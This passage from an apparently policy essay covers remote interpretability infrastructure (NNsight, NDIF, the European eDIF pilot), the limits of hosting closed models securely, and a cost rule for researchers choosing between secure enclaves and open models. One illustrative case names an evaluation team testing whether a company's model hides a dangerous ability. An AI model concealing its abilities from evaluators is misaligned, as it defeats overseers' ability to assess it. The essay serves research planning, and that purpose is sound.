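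Researchers use it through NNsight, an extension of PyTorch, the software that most of them already use to build and run models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with a version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion weights. The researcher gives the model the unfinished sentence "The truth is the" and sets three chosen neurons in one layer to a high value. The model then reverses its meaning and produces a word such as "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The experiment runs as follows:

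1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that name the layer, the neurons and the new value, and mark which results to keep.
2. NNsight turns these lines into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points at which they read from the model's calculation or write back into it.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to the server, which carries out the listed operations at the right moments while the model runs.
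4. The server returns only the results that the researcher marked.

Researchers can move an experiment from their own machine to NDIF by adding one setting to the code. They can therefore develop a method on a small model locally and run the same code on a large one, as NDIF's *The Fabric* suggests. NNsight can also check locally that tensor sizes and data types match, which catches many errors before the job goes to the server. Hardware enclave trials used mock models for much the same purpose.

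The intervention graph also lets many researchers share one loaded copy of a model, because each experiment leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, Garçon, let researchers run any code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say this made sharing unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy, at much greater expense.

Sharing a model saves time as well as hardware. A researcher who books time on a supercomputer has to load the model before each session, and loading time grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. On NDIF the model is already loaded, and sending a request adds a fairly constant delay. NDIF was therefore faster for models with about 3 billion weights or more, in tests that ranged from 125 million to 66 billion.

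Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt the system for closed models and consider this technically feasible, but they haven't shown that it would keep a model secret. Researchers must currently download a version of the model without its weights before sending a request. This reveals the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. The host would also have to restrict which results researchers could mark for return, since someone could otherwise request the weights. A company that closed these gaps would be reintroducing output review, which NDIF does not have.

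### Who uses it, and for which models

Access to NDIF is free, and the main condition is a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models with up to 405 billion weights. The largest is the Llama model that Meta released in 2024, so researchers can study a very large model, but not one with the capabilities of the newest systems.

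NDIF lists 32 papers that used its service, but it may have missed some because it relies partly on authors to report their work. It also claims more than 100 universities and labs but doesn't explain what it counted, and the figure might include groups that only run NNsight on their own machines. Thirty-two papers is a respectable start for a new service, but without knowing how many users registered or which models they chose, it is hard to tell how many researchers had been waiting for such a service.

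The European counterpart, the European Deep Inference Fabric (eDIF), has published more detail. Heithoff and colleagues ran a pilot of it at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They advertised the pilot by email and on Discord to people already working on interpretability. Twenty-nine people applied. The team chose 16 applicants from seven countries who had relevant expertise, needed the computing power and planned experiments that the hardware could support.

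The pilot had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and three models took up all of them.

| Model | Weights | GPUs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 | Frequent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 2 | Frequent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71 billion | 5 | Occasional |

GPT-2 small needs well under a gigabyte of memory, but models couldn't share a GPU, so most of that card sat idle. The server handled requests in the order they arrived. Use was light at first but rose to more than 700 requests on one day in the final week, when the system sometimes froze. Some users waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. Secrecy did not cause that delay, so a weight access scheme that allowed users to download activations would have the same problem even before it added security checks.

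It would also be impractical for a host to approve each request separately, since at most 16 people made 700 in a day. At the OpenMined pilot's 28 minutes per evaluation, those requests would have taken about 327 hours. Many were probably small variations on the same experiment, which a host could approve together.

Users who gave feedback rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use, and all of them wanted to keep their access. About half thought it had saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person estimated more than 50 per cent. Heithoff and colleagues say that few people gave feedback, and these proportions would fit just six respondents. People who found the service useful were probably more likely to reply.

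### Demand when computing power is the obstacle

These projects show that interpretability researchers will work on other people's machines if it saves them trouble. A secure data enclave gives an economist access to records but otherwise makes the work harder, whereas NDIF makes the work easier by supplying the hardware and much of the engineering. NDIF also spares researchers the usual application for supercomputer time. Fleming and colleagues complain that supercomputing centres allocate time based on promised results, which suits exploratory research poorly.

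It is less clear that researchers wanted larger models. The eDIF users could use a model with 71 billion weights but mostly chose GPT-2, which runs on a laptop, or the 8-billion-weight model. They most often asked for modern, compact models to be added. Some people may have used GPT-2 while learning the system, and models spread across several GPUs sometimes crashed, which would have discouraged use of the largest one. Six weeks is also a short time to begin an ambitious experiment. Even so, the users' choices match those in the 184 papers and suggest that hardware was only part of the reason for studying small models.

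A researcher could test this by repeating the count of papers for the years since NDIF opened. If hardware had been holding people back, authors with a US affiliation should have moved to larger models faster than authors elsewhere who couldn't use the service. The logic is the same as in the comparison between universities with and without a research data centre. The test would need to account for foreign authors with American collaborators, and for other reasons American groups might have gained more computing power over the same period.

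Demand for hosted open models is a poor guide to demand for closed ones. NDIF has no secret weights to protect, so its users avoid most of the burdens that keep economists away from research data centres. But it also can't offer a closed model, which is the main attraction of a weight access scheme. A scheme could therefore draw fewer people than NDIF, or different people. If it included free computing power, some applicants would want the GPUs and care little about the model. The host could test for this by offering an open model on the same machines and seeing which model people used.

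### Waiting for access or waiting for an open model

A researcher who wants the capabilities of today's best closed model can apply for access or wait for an open model to catch up. Reviews by a single agency under the US common application have averaged 75 days since its launch, and the hosts estimate three to four months for security clearance, so a newcomer to a scheme with the same procedures would wait about 5.5 to 6.5 months. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 months. If both figures held, the researcher could download an equally capable open model about 1.5 to 2.5 months before getting into the enclave.

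Other estimates of the lag reverse the result. Fleming and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of six months to a year. The table shows which comes first for three waiting times. The shortest is the upper end of Meta's estimate for approving a lead researcher for its Content Library.

| Wait for access | Open models lag by 4 months | By 6 months | By 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | Open model first, by 2.5 months | Open model first, by 0.5 months | Enclave first, by 5.5 months |
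| 5.5 months | Open model first, by 1.5 months | Enclave first, by 0.5 months | Enclave first, by 6.5 months |
| 1.5 months | Enclave first, by 2.5 months | Enclave first, by 4.5 months | Enclave first, by 10.5 months |

An AI company wouldn't have to copy the Census Bureau's clearance process, which follows federal rules for people who handle confidential records. It could admit a researcher in weeks if it trusted the university's checks or offered less sensitive models. Admission might also take longer than either waiting time, because neither includes drafting the application or negotiating a contract.

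The comparison also treats models with equal scores as equivalent. An index combines results from many tests into one number, so two models can match overall while one is much better at programming and the other at biology. They will also have been trained differently, and may differ in the respects that matter to a safety researcher. The lag indicates roughly when researchers can study a given level of ability, but those who need the closed model itself may never get access to it.

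The terms of access matter as much as the wait. If approval covers only the model named in the application, open models will, on Epoch AI's estimate, already have matched it by the time the researcher enters the enclave. If approval also covers the company's newer models, she waits only once and stays about four months ahead of anyone using open models for the rest of her project. For a three-year project, a six-month wait might well be worth it. A host that wants more users could therefore benefit considerably from approving people for a series of models, even if it can't speed up its reviews.

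### A rule for choosing

A researcher should use the enclave when the extra value of studying the closed model exceeds the extra cost in time and money:

*V*(closed) − *V*(open) > *m* × *t* + *f*

*V*(closed) is the value of the study with the closed model, and *V*(open) is the value of the best project the researcher could do without it. *t* is the number of working months lost by using the enclave, *m* is the cost of each lost month, and *f* covers fees, travel and legal work. A month of waiting counts as lost only if the researcher can't use it for something else.

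The table applies the rule to two cases. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Doctoral student | Funded evaluation team of four |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How language models represent lies | Whether one company's model hides a dangerous ability |
| Extra value of the closed model | $6,000 | $400,000 |
| Time lost while waiting | 3 months, $9,000 | 1 month, $48,000 |
| Time lost to slower work inside | 2 months, $6,000 | 1 month, $48,000 |
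| Fees, travel and legal work | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Total extra cost | $17,000 | $126,000 |
| Better choice | Open-weight model | Enclave |

The student's time costs $3,000 a month, and she would give up two months' work to include the closed model in her paper. The team's time costs $48,000 a month, but it can spend most of the wait on other contracts. The enclave costs the team over seven times as much as it costs the student, but the team should still use it because it can't answer its client's question with an open model.

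If the student applied early and spent the wait developing her method on an open model, she would lose no time and her total cost would fall to $8,000. If the host also paid her fees and travel, the cost would equal the benefit and she might choose either option. An open model can therefore be preparation for an enclave as well as an alternative to it. This works best if the enclave runs the same tools, so that she doesn't have to rewrite her code.

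The rule assumes that the host will approve the application. The team must spend $78,000 on waiting and legal work before the host decides, and approval would then be worth $352,000 to it, net of the cost of slower work. The team should apply only if its chance of approval is above 78 ÷ 352, or about 22 per cent. The statistics division of the US tax authority has approved 19 per cent of the applications it has decided, so at those odds even this team would be better off not applying.
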